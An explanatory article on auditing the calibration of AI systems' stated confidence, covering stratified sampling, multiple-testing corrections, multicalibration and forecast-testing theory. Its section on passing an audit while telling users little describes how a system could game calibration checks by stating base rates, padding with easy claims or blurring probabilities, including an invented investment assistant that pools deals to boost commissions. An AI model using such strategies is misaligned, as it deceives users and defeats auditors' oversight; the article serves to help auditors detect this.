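A simulation in October 2026 compared equal, proportional and Neyman allocation using GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 80.54% of which were correct. It divided the answers by stated confidence, drew 5,000 audits at each of several sizes, and compared each audit's estimate with the true accuracy. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional and 2.41 under Neyman. The Neyman figure used the true accuracies, which a real audit would have to estimate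 from a pilot, so a real audit could do worse.

A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, and it would have needed about a quarter more labels to match proportional allocation. Equal allocation did much worse than the plain random sample because the model's confidence was concentrated in a few ranges, so most of its checks went to ranges that contained few answers.

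Proportional allocation also gives the best guarantee available from Hoeffding's inequality without knowing anything about the accuracies. The guarantee is loose, however. It requires 738 labels to be within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, when about 240 would normally be enough for a model with GPT-5.5's accuracy.

These results are about the error in a single overall figure. If the auditor wants to judge each type separately, equal allocation can still be the right choice, because the precision for a type depends on how many of its claims are checked and hardly at all on how common it is. A type that makes up 1% of the population needs about as many checks as one that makes up 60% for the same precision.

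The auditor can also multiply each π<sub>j</sub>*S*<sub>j</sub> in Neyman's formula by the severity of an error of that type. The resulting allocation minimizes the uncertainty in the severity-weighted gap instead of the ordinary one.

### An invented audit of 12,000 claims

A hypothetical research assistant makes 12,000 claims in a month, and its developer can pay for 1,200 checks. The table gives the true accuracies, which the auditor doesn't know.

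| Type | Claims | Average stated confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 8,000 | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Statistics | 2,500 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Absence claims | 1,000 | 85% | 68% | 17 points |
| Forecasts | 500 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| All | 12,000 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 0 |

If every claim had the average confidence of its type, all 12,000 would fall into the bin from 80% to 90%, so an ECE with ten equal-width bins would also be zero. Grouping the claims by exact confidence would give an ECE of 5.3 points, but would not show that absence claims were the main problem.

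The next table shows the number of checks under four allocations, with the 95% margin for each accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives every type 150 checks and divides the other 600 proportionally.

| Type | Proportional | Neyman | Equal | 150 each, rest proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 800 (±1.9) | 676 (±2.0) | 300 (±3.1) | 550 (±2.3) |
| Statistics | 250 (±5.0) | 311 (±4.4) | 300 (±4.5) | 275 (±4.7) |
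| Absence claims | 100 (±9.1) | 145 (±7.6) | 300 (±5.3) | 200 (±6.5) |
| Forecasts | 50 (±12.0) | 68 (±10.3) | 300 (±4.9) | 175 (±6.4) |
| All | 1,200 (±1.9) | 1,200 (±1.8) | 1,200 (±2.3) | 1,200 (±1.9) |

Moving from proportional to equal allocation narrows the margin for absence claims from 9.1 to 5.3 points and widens the overall margin only from 1.9 to 2.3. That is worthwhile if people act on absence claims. Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional here, because the types differ much less in standard deviation than in size. The mixed allocation is a sensible default for an auditor who needs both an overall figure and some information about each type, because it keeps the overall margin at 1.9 points and nearly halves the margin for forecasts.

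Differences in how serious errors are could justify concentrating the checks even further. If a wrong absence claim were ten times as serious as any other error, Neyman's rule weighted by seriousness would allocate about 695 of the 1,200 checks to absence claims.

Suppose the auditor chooses equal allocation, and the sample happens to match the true accuracies exactly. The auditor finds that 276 simple facts, 240 statistics, 204 absence claims and 225 forecasts are correct. That is 945 out of 1,200, or 79%, against an average confidence of 84.5%. The apparent overconfidence of almost 6 points arises because the raw total gives forecasts as much weight as simple facts, which are 16 times as common. Weighting each type by its share of the 12,000 claims gives the correct overall result, 86.8% for both confidence and accuracy.

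These margins hold if the claims are independent and the 12,000 are a small part of a much larger supply. If the auditor wants to describe only this month's claims, the margins are narrower, because checking 300 of 500 forecasts leaves only 200 unchecked. Choi and colleagues' variance formula then multiplies each type's variance by 1 − *n*<sub>j</sub>/*N*<sub>j</sub>, where *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of claims of that type checked and *N*<sub>j</sub> is the total number of that type. For forecasts, this reduces the margin from 4.9 to 3.1 points.

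### Testing several types at once

If the auditor tests each type separately at the usual 5% level, all four fail. A calibrated system would show a gap at least this large about 2% of the time for statistics, 3% for simple facts, 4% for forecasts and almost never for absence claims. But even if the system were calibrated on every type, four independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time.

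The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a type fails only if its probability is below 1.25%. Only absence claims fail here. *Holm's method* gives the same overall protection and sometimes detects more. It compares the smallest probability with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3 and so on, and stops at the first that isn't small enough. Here it stops at statistics, whose 2% is above the 1.67% threshold, so again only absence claims fail.

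A Bonferroni correction for testing 20 types of claim less than doubles the number of checks needed per type. Testing whether claims stated with 90% confidence are only 85% accurate takes 316 checks if the auditor tests one type, and about 580 per type if the auditor tests 20. The correction has to cover every test the auditor ran, including any left out of the report.

Dey and colleagues encountered the same problem when checking their own statistical tests. They measured false-alarm rates in 46 cases where nothing was wrong. One case had a rate of 6.3%, with a 95% interval that excluded the intended 5%. With 46 intervals, about two should exclude the true rate by chance. A rerun with new random numbers gave 4.7%, and the original excess was not significant after Holm's correction.

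For the invented audit, a fair published verdict would read like this:

> In March, the assistant made 12,000 checkable claims. The auditor sorted them into four types before checking any, then checked 300 of each type, chosen at random. The assistant is overconfident when it says that something does not exist or has not happened. Its stated confidence in these claims averaged 85%, but 68% were correct, a gap of 17 points (between 10 and 24 after allowing for four tests). Users should check such claims before acting on them. Simple facts were correct 92% of the time against a stated 88%, statistics 80% against 85%, and forecasts 75% against 80%. With four tests, gaps of this size could be due to chance, so the auditor reached no verdict on these types. Over all claims, weighted by how common each type is, confidence and accuracy were both 86.8%, with a margin of 2.3 points on the accuracy,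 but these averages do not apply to any single type.

The verdict starts with the type that failed, because the overall figure alone would reassure a reader. It labels the other three types "no verdict" instead of "calibrated". In this example, statistics and forecasts are in fact 5 points overconfident, but the audit was too small to establish it.

### Types too small to judge alone

Types with few claims, such as forecasts, are hard to judge. With the 50 checks that proportional allocation gives forecasts, an exact 5% test would detect their 5-point gap only about one time in ten. With 300 checks, it would detect the gap about half the time. Reaching the usual 80% detection rate would take about 528 checks, but the system made only 500 forecasts. The simplest solution is to collect forecasts for another month or two, if the system stays the same.

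An auditor can merge types that contain few claims. Choi and colleagues merged neighbouring ranges of confidence until each contained at least 25 answers. That was enough for estimating overall accuracy, which was their purpose, but not for judging a single range. Even if an auditor checked all 25 answers in a range and found 80% correct, that estimate of the system's accuracy in the range would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

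Merging types can also hide the calibration error that the division was meant to reveal. If the auditor merged the absence claims with the simple facts, the combined type would look slightly underconfident, with 87.7% average confidence and 89.3% accuracy. The auditor should merge types only if they are likely to err in the same direction and users would treat them alike. The plan should specify which types the auditor will merge if there are too few claims.

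A gentler alternative is *partial pooling*, which moves each type's estimated gap towards the average gap, with noisier estimates moving more. If the true gaps typically differ from the average by τ and an estimate has a standard error of σ, partial pooling multiplies the estimate's distance from the average by τ²/(τ² + σ²). Suppose τ is 5 points and the average gap is zero. With 50 checks, the estimated gap for forecasts has a standard error of 6.1 points, so partial pooling reduces a measured gap of 5 points to 2.

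Partial pooling reduces the typical error over many types, but it can distort the estimate for an unusual type. With 100 checks, it would shrink the estimated gap for absence claims from 17 points to 9. The auditor should therefore publish the unpooled figures as well.

### Multicalibration

Strata can't overlap, but the groups that matter to users often do. A medical forecast in Spanish belongs to three groups. *Multicalibration* requires calibration in every group on a list, however much the groups overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a measure of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They were concerned about, for example, a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying. Those probabilities can be calibrated for the community as a whole and still be unfair to its creditworthy members.

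Let *C* be the list of groups, *x*<sub>i</sub> the stated confidence of claim *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub> its true chance of being correct. For a group *S* on the list, let *S*<sub>v</sub> be the claims in *S* with confidence *v*. The system is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group *S* in *C* and every confidence *v*,

| average of (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>) over *S*<sub>v</sub> | ≤ α

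The definition lets the auditor set aside up to a share α of each group, so a confidence level that the system rarely used in a group can't determine the result. If every claim in the invented audit carried its type's average confidence and the list contained only the four types, the system would meet a 5-point tolerance for three types and fail for absence claims.

Some newer definitions are more lenient towards small groups. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, measure the error as the largest value of

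| E[*c*(*X*) *w*(*f*(*X*)) (*Y* − *f*(*X*))] |

where *f*(*X*) is the confidence, *Y* is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, *c* picks out a group and *w* a range of confidence. This compact form includes several measures as special cases. With one group containing everything and *w* free to take any values between −1 and 1, it becomes ECE. But because it averages over all claims, it multiplies each group's gap by the group's size. In the invented audit, absence claims would contribute only 1.4 points (a twelfth of 17) and simple facts 2.7 points. The measure would pick out simple facts as the worst group, though an error of 4 points in the safe direction is hardly the main problem. An auditor concerned about rare, dangerous claims should use the original definition, which compares each gap with the tolerance regardless of the group's size.

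Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave a method for making confidences multicalibrated. In outline, it works like this:

1. For each group and confidence level, compare the average confidence with the share correct in a labelled sample, skipping combinations with too few claims.
2. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift the confidence of every claim in that combination by the size of the gap.
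3. Go through the list again, because a shift in one group can upset the calibration of another that overlaps with it.
4. Stop when no combination has too large a gap.

The loop has to end because each shift improves the Brier score by lowering it, and the score can't fall below zero. If the auditor knows the gap exactly, the score falls by the square of the gap times the combination's share of all claims. Moving the absence claims from 85% to 68% lowers the score by 0.17²/12 = 0.0024. Correcting all four types lowers it from 0.1124 to 0.1083.

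An audit requires only the first pass through step 1, because the shifts correct the confidences and the audit is about the ones users saw. But experiments with the full loop can show which groups are worth auditing. Fedorova and colleagues applied a version of the loop to Qwen3-8B's confidence scores on four sets of questions. On MMLU, the Brier score was 0.137 after a single correction for all answers, 0.127 after corrections by topic, and 0.113 after corrections by features of the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Using both topics and features gave 0.112. On PopQA, a trivia set, corrections by topic worked better than corrections by reasoning features, so neither kind of group can always replace the other.

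### What multicalibration costs in labels

For a fixed system, the number of labels needed to measure every gap depends on the required precision, the size of the groups and the number of groups. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, proved that random sampling needs at most a constant times

log(|*C*|/(δλ)) / (ε²γψ)

labels. Here ε is the precision, γ the smallest group's share of all claims, ψ the smallest share of a group's claims that fall in a confidence range the auditor wants to test, |*C*| the number of groups, λ the width of each range, and δ the permitted chance of failure.

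The number of groups has little effect on the required sample size because it appears inside a logarithm, so doubling it adds only a fixed amount to the numerator. Small groups increase the sample size much more. In the invented audit, forecasts make up 4.2% of the claims. For a precision of 5 points on a confidence range containing a tenth of the forecasts, 1/(ε²γψ) is 96,000, before the logarithm and the constant. This number is large mostly because claims are drawn at random, and only one in 240 would be a forecast in that range. An auditor who already knows each claim's type and confidence can avoid this by sampling directly from the forecasts in that range.

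Correcting the confidences takes more labels than measuring the gaps. After the first shift, which claims share a confidence level depends on the labels already used, so the same sample can make the remaining gaps look smaller than they are. Drawing a new sample for every shift would avoid this problem but require many more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead compare a guess of each group's accuracy with the sample. If the guess is close, the comparison returns only that fact, and otherwise it returns a slightly noisy correction. This reveals so little about individual labels that the method can keep using one sample.

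*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determined, up to logarithmic factors, how the number of labels needed for correction grows as the tolerated error ε shrinks. If the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the number is proportional to 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. For a fixed list, or for ordinary calibration, it is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. A fixed list can still require many labels, because ten overlapping groups can divide the claims into as many as 1,024 combinations. The paper weights errors by group size, so its result doesn't guarantee a small gap in every small group.

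### Errors in groups nobody listed

An auditor can list only the groups that come to mind. A program can search a very large collection of groups, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, making a system multicalibrated is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution.

Dey and colleagues' October 2026 test looks for a pattern in the errors without searching group by group. It starts with each claim's *residual*, which is the label minus the stated confidence. At 80% confidence, a correct claim has a residual of 0.2 and an incorrect one −0.8. The auditor also needs features that describe each claim, such as its subject or length, and a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two claims' features are. With one claim from each of *J* prompts, the test calculates

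Σ *r*<sub>i</sub> *r*<sub>j</sub> *k*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *z*<sub>j</sub>) / (*J*(*J* − 1))

over all ordered pairs of different claims, where *r* is a residual, *z* a claim's features and *k* the kernel. If the system is calibrated whatever the features are, this averages zero. If similar claims tend to be wrong in the same direction, it is positive. For example, two wrong conversions between minutes and hours, both made at 80% confidence, contribute 0.64 times their similarity.

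To measure how large a value chance could produce, the test subtracts the average contribution from each prompt's contribution, multiplies the results by random numbers that average zero, and recalculates the total 1,999 times. If the auditor has several answers to each prompt, the test first averages each prompt's answers and then compares only different prompts.

In the simulation, the system stated either 35% or 65% confidence in each claim. Half of the claims belonged to a subgroup that was right 5 percentage points more often than stated, and the other half were right 5 percentage points less often. The errors cancelled at both confidence levels. The table shows how often each test reported a problem in 2,000 runs.

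| Prompts | Test using confidence only | Kernel test with confidence and subgroup | Test aimed at the subgroup alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 12.65% | 19.4% |
| 500 | 5.4% | 44.45% | 65.4% |
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 97.9% | 99.8% |

The test that used only confidence reported a problem about 5% of the time, its intended false-alarm rate, however many prompts it had. The kernel test needed about 2,000 prompts to be dependable. Larger errors were much easier to detect. When the errors were 10 points, the kernel test found the problem 36% of the time with 100 prompts and 97% of the time with 500. The last column shows how much detection power is lost by looking for several patterns at once, since a test aimed at the right subgroup did better at every sample size.

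The auditor doesn't have to list groups for this test, but does have to choose the features. In the simulation, one feature recorded exactly which subgroup each claim belonged to. A real auditor might know the subgroups only roughly, and would then detect the errors less often. If none of the features is related to the problem, the test can't find it, no matter how many prompts the auditor uses.

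A positive result doesn't identify the faulty claims either. Dey and colleagues ran the kernel test on real model outputs with adjusted confidences. It detected remaining errors in all 30 settings, while a more conservative version detected them in none. To locate such errors, they used decision trees, which repeatedly split the answers by their features, and confirmed any suspicious group on new prompts.

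This revealed a fault the researchers hadn't anticipated. One group of Qwen's answers had an average confidence of 91.6%, but only 1.2% were correct. Almost all of these answers had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, and the 20 that the researchers inspected had all broken off before giving a final answer. A rule that flagged answers of exactly 1,024 tokens picked out nearly the same group. An auditor of that system could make cut-off answers a separate type in the next plan and sort them by length alone before checking any claims.

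## How a system can pass a calibration audit while telling users little

Even if an audit finds no miscalibration in any type of claim, users may learn almost nothing from the system's stated confidence. Calibration requires only that stated probabilities match how often claims are true, and a system can achieve this with probabilities that reflect only part of the information it has. A vendor could design a system to do this, but ordinary training can have the same effect, and the audit figures alone don't show which was the cause.

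### Stating the base rate

The crudest way to pass is to assign the base rate to every claim, like the system in the earlier example that always gives 77%. The developer needs to know only that number, which a previous audit of similar claims would provide.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on even ones. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25.

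Measured calibration favours the second kind of forecaster, because a sample always contains some random error. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) proved in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never increases the measured ECE, smooth calibration error or distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. Merging groups of claims lets chance gaps in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the true accuracies in the invented audit of 400 claims were 52%, 74% and 91%. A system that stated exactly those numbers would have a measured ECE of about 2.7 points on average, and one that always said 77% would have about 1.6. An auditor who ranked the two by ECE would usually prefer the less informative one.

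### Padding with easy claims

A system can also hide overconfident claims among easy ones. Suppose it makes 100 forecasts at 80% confidence and only 60 come true. If it adds 100 trivial facts, also at 80%, and all are correct, then 160 of the 200 claims are correct and the ECE is zero. The errors cancel completely only if the trivial claims have the same stated confidence as the forecasts. Trivial claims at 99% confidence would lower the ECE, but not to zero.

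The system can state high confidence in everything and still pass the audit if it adds enough easy claims. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can make ECE deceptively low. If the same 100 forecasts come with 1,900 trivial facts, all correct, overall accuracy is 98%. A system that gives every claim 98% confidence then has an ECE of zero, although only 60% of its forecasts are correct and it is overconfident on them by 38 points.

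Padding also improves the Brier score. In the first example, the score falls from 0.28 for the forecasts alone to 0.16 for all 200 claims. An audit that uses the Brier score therefore still needs the relevance rule and separate results for each type of claim.

### Blurring strong and weak claims together

Blurring is harder to notice because the system's confidence still varies and its higher numbers still go with higher accuracy. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, give an example in which each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A second forecaster knows these probabilities but says only 60% or 40%, and a third says 100% or 0%.

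In the ten-day example, the truthful forecaster says 80% on five days, and it rains on four of them; this forecaster says 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. The second forecaster says 60% on five days, and it rains on three of them; this forecaster says 40% on the other five, and it rains on two. Both pass the calibration test. The third forecaster says 100% on five days but fails the test because it rains on only four of them.

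The second forecaster can keep this up indefinitely by mixing the two kinds of day. On days with an 80% chance of rain, this forecaster says 60% two-thirds of the time and 40% otherwise. On days with a 20% chance, the forecaster says 40% two-thirds of the time and 60% otherwise. The 60% group then contains two days with an 80% chance for every day with a 20% chance, so its average chance of rain is (2 × 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6.

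The next table gives the expected results. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the forecasts don't separate rainy days from dry ones.

| Forecasts | Calibration test | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, 80% and 20% | Pass | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
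| Blurred, 60% and 40% | Pass | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Extreme, 100% and 0% | Fail | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The forecaster who fails the audit with extreme forecasts is more useful than the one who passes with blurred forecasts. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 30% would make the same choices with the extreme forecasts as with the truthful ones, but would carry it every day with the blurred ones. The extreme forecasts are also easy to repair. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can improve by replacing each number with the frequency of rain on earlier days that got the same number, which would turn 100% into about 80%. Relabelling can't repair the blurred forecasts, because users can't tell which of the 60% days had a higher chance of rain.

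Jain and Perchet prove that calibration permits only this kind of blurring. In the long run, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities must be averages of truthful ones, and any such averaging can pass. The forecaster can give 20% days and 80% days the same averaged probability, but can't keep saying 90% when the true probability never exceeds 80%. The proof assumes that the pattern behind the outcomes doesn't change over time and that the test's tolerance shrinks slowly enough for a truthful forecaster to pass.

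This lets a forecaster with its own interests withhold detail in whatever way benefits it. In an invented example, an investment assistant earns a commission whenever a client invests, and clients invest if the chance of success is at least 50%. Of the deals it assesses, 40% have an 80% chance of success and 60% have a 20% chance. If the assistant reports these chances truthfully, clients invest in 40% of the deals. But it can pool all the good deals with an equal number of bad ones, report a 50% chance for each, and report 20% for the rest. Clients then invest in 80% of the deals, half of which succeed. The assistant is perfectly calibrated and has doubled its commissions, but its clients no longer benefit from its knowledge.

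Jain and Perchet's main theorem shows that, if the penalty for failing the test is large enough, the most such a forecaster can gain equals what it could get by publicly committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Economists call the problem of choosing such a rule *Bayesian persuasion*. Jain and Perchet apply the theorem to a hypothetical financial platform that benefits from precise forecasts and also from users spending longer looking for information. When the true chances are 5% and 95%, the best strategy that keeps the platform calibrated, for suitable values of these benefits, is to say 15% and 85%. By the formula for a calibrated forecaster, this raises the Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.1275.

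### Forecasters who know nothing

A forecaster needs to know the true chances to choose the most profitable blur, but doesn't need to know anything about the subject to be calibrated. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days. The proof in Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the subject, treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature:

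1. The forecaster may use only round numbers, such as whole percentages. Nature chooses the weather and tries to make the calibration error as large as possible.
2. Suppose Nature had to announce the probabilities it would use to choose each day's weather. The forecaster could then calculate each day's chance of rain, state the nearest round number and be almost calibrated.
3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that if a player can limit its losses against every announced strategy, it has a single randomised strategy that limits them equally well without any announcement.

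The resulting forecasts depend only on past forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster has to randomise because the weather in this game can react to the forecaster's rule. Without randomisation, Nature could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Foster and Hart note that rules without randomisation are enough for a weaker form of calibration that tolerates small changes in the forecasts.

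Stricter tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. In *Any Inspection Is Manipulable*, Lehrer (2001) considered an inspector who draws a check at random. Each check compares average forecasts with frequencies on some selection of events. A forecaster who knows how likely each check is to be drawn, but not which one the inspector drew, can pass almost all of them. The forecaster can also pass every check on a countably infinite list at once.

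Alvaro Sandroni later extended the result beyond calibration. He showed that if a test ends after a finite number of forecasts and passes a truthful forecaster with at least 95% probability, whatever the truth is, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it with at least 95% probability. Foster and Vohra illustrate the difficulty with a one-day test. Almost any forecast for that day could be the truth, so a test that rarely fails a truthful forecaster has to pass nearly everyone.

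Three conditions lie behind these results, and an AI system that answers a batch of questions usually meets only two of them:

- **Randomised forecasts.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they could in principle randomise their confidence. This matters little if the questions concern settled facts, which can't react to the answers.
- **Feedback after each outcome.** A system that answers 1,000 questions in one batch sees no labels in between, so it can't follow the Foster–Vohra strategy. A forecasting system that learns each week how its earlier questions turned out comes much closer.
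- **A known test.** Developers usually know it, since ECE, its usual bins and many benchmarks are public.

The lack of feedback also prevents a subtler trick, which is to offset earlier errors with deliberately bad forecasts. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) found that existing measures for sequences of forecasts can reward this. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rained on seven. The forecaster can say 50% again on the next four days, knowing that they will be dry. It has then rained on seven of 14 days, which matches the forecasts and hides the earlier error. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that scoring a random selection of days removes this incentive, but finds that one measure still rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

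Asking the questions in a batch does not prevent the simpler methods. A system can still state a base rate learned from earlier questions if the new ones are similar. A system that knows how reliable its answers are can also blur them without feedback.

### Scoring rules and resolution

Foster and Hart conclude that auditors should test expertise with the Brier score instead of calibration alone. The Brier score is strictly proper, so blurring a forecast always worsens its expected score. The most useful comparison is with a forecaster who always states the base rate. In the rain example, that forecaster scores 0.25, so the truthful forecasts improve on it by 36% and the blurred ones by only 4%.

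An auditor can't tell from a single Brier score whether forecasts are less informative than they could be. A score of 0.24 doesn't show whether the weather is really that unpredictable or the forecaster could have scored 0.16. Foster and Vohra say more generally that scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters but can't validate one forecaster when the best possible score is unknown.

Hartline and colleagues offer a calibration measure that doesn't reward forecasters for always stating the base rate. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, it totals the differences between confidence and outcome separately for the claims below and above the cutoff, then adds the squares of the two totals. The measure is the average of this sum over all cutoffs, divided by the square of the number of claims. Its expected value is lowest when the forecaster is truthful, because chance contributes the same amount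 whatever the forecasts are. But the penalty for always stating the base rate approaches zero as the number of claims grows, because the base rate is calibrated and a calibration measure must approach zero for any calibrated forecaster. The measure therefore removes the incentive to state the base rate instead of a truthful forecast, but it doesn't reward forecasts for being informative.

Reporting resolution or AUROC beside calibration exposes the crudest methods, and *CALIBER* (2026), a study of when models should state their confidence, reports AUROC and the Brier score with ECE for this reason. But AUROC can also make a system look more useful than it is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. A method that based its confidence only on the difficulty of the question had a perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Users could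 learn from its confidence which questions were hard, but not which of two answers to the same question to believe.

### Types of claim the system doesn't know about

An auditor can make it riskier for a system to always report the base rate by not disclosing in advance how the audit will group the claims. A system that assigns 77% to every claim will fail on any type whose accuracy is clearly different, if the sample is large enough. Secrecy helps less with obvious types, such as forecasts and statistics, because a developer can guess them. In the invented audit of 12,000 claims, a system that assigned 92% to every simple fact, 80% to every statistic, 68% to every absence claim and 75% to every forecast would pass on all four types. Users would learn that absence claims are less reliable than simple facts, but not which absence claims to doubt.

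An auditor can best detect a blur by grouping days according to what the forecaster knew. On days after rain, the blurred forecasts average 53%, but it rains 80% of the time. A test that groups days only by forecast does not detect this 27-point gap. The auditor has to think of grouping by the previous day's weather, however, and a reasonable-looking grouping can easily miss the pattern. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% passes on odd days and on even days, but rain always follows two dry days in a row.

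Lehrer showed that a forecaster who gets feedback and knows how the inspector chooses checks can prepare for all of them, so keeping the checks secret offers limited protection. A secret list of checks is still worthwhile for a batch of answers, as long as the dated audit plan includes it.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same claims

A second forecaster can help expose uninformative forecasts even if the auditor knows nothing about the subject. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose *cross-calibration*, which groups events by the combination of probabilities the two forecasters gave. If one says 40% and the other says 30% on the same set of occasions, the event can't happen both 40% and 30% of the time, so with enough occasions at least one of them will fail the test.

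On about a sixth of all days in the rain example, the truthful forecaster says 80% and the blurring forecaster says 40%. It rains on 80% of those days, so the blurring forecaster fails, even though each of that forecaster's own groups looked perfect. A few dozen such days would normally be enough to show the failure.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes their test whatever the other forecasters do. When such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one fails for all but a topologically small set of possible processes, though that set isn't necessarily improbable. Without an informed forecaster, a stricter version of the test still almost always prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, but it also fails some who know the true probabilities. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* adds that ignorant forecasters can jointly manipulate tests that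 let them state precise probabilities instead of ranges.

An auditor may want to know only which of two forecasters is better. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, recommend comparing them by the likelihood ratio of their forecasts. Suppose rain each day is a fair coin flip, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. After five wet days and five dry ones, the ratio is about 135 to 1 in favour of the first, although both are wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also show that no test can always rank the correct forecaster above every possible rival.

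The auditor has to give both AI systems the same claims and ask each for a probability. The second system should be as different from the first as possible, because two models with similar training may fail to distinguish between the same claims, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

### A test that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate

In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) avoid the earlier impossibility results by requiring much more of the forecaster, who must submit a complete theory before seeing any data. The theory must give the probability of the next outcome after every possible history, including histories that never occur. For each theory, the test selects a set of outcome sequences to which the theory assigns zero probability, and rejects the theory if one of them occurs. A true theory therefore passes with probability one. The sets for different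 theories overlap so much that, however the forecaster chooses a theory at random, there are sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

The test is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can write down what the model would say after every possible history, although an auditor with a fixed copy could at least ask it about some events that didn't happen. The original test also needs infinitely many outcomes, and a modified version that can reject a theory in finite time has a small chance of rejecting the true one. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that an ignorant forecaster can fail, not that failure is likely, and they don't confidently recommend using the test.

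Another approach limits the forecaster's computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knew how to do efficiently on ordinary computers.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) screen forecasters with a contract instead of a test. The forecaster accepts a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely and pays a penalty if it happens. If experts' only advantage is what they know at the start, any contract that every expert would accept also attracts every charlatan. But if experts can investigate after accepting, a contract can deter some charlatans. In one example with two outcomes, a pilot study cuts an undecided expert's risk of paying the penalty from 50% to 37.5%. Under any contract, though, a charlatan with certain beliefs would still accept. A hospital could offer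 such a contract to a vendor, which has money to lose, but it would test the vendor's ability to investigate more than the calibration of its model.

### Training a model to state informative confidence

Developers can also use a scoring rule as the reward in training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model only for correct answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with a method they call RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model states an answer and a confidence *c*, and receives

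*y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier penalty.

If the reward were based on the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. RLCR prevents this by also rewarding correctness. If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. A logarithmic penalty wouldn't remove the loophole, because an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for an answer certain to be wrong.

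The reward also corresponds to what users want from confidence. Because *y* is either 0 or 1, the reward equals 2*cy* − *c*². *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives the same expression from users who each act on an answer only if its confidence reaches some threshold *t*. They gain 1 − *t* if the answer is correct and lose *t* if it isn't. Summing their results over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half of the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same reward by similar reasoning. If half of a model's answers have an 80% chance of being correct and half have a 20% chance, honest confidence earns 0.34 on average. Blurring to 60% and 40% earns 0.26, and always saying 50% earns 0.25.

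Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Method | Correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding only correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
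| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Always stating 62.1% | 62.1% | 0 | 0.235 | 0.50 |

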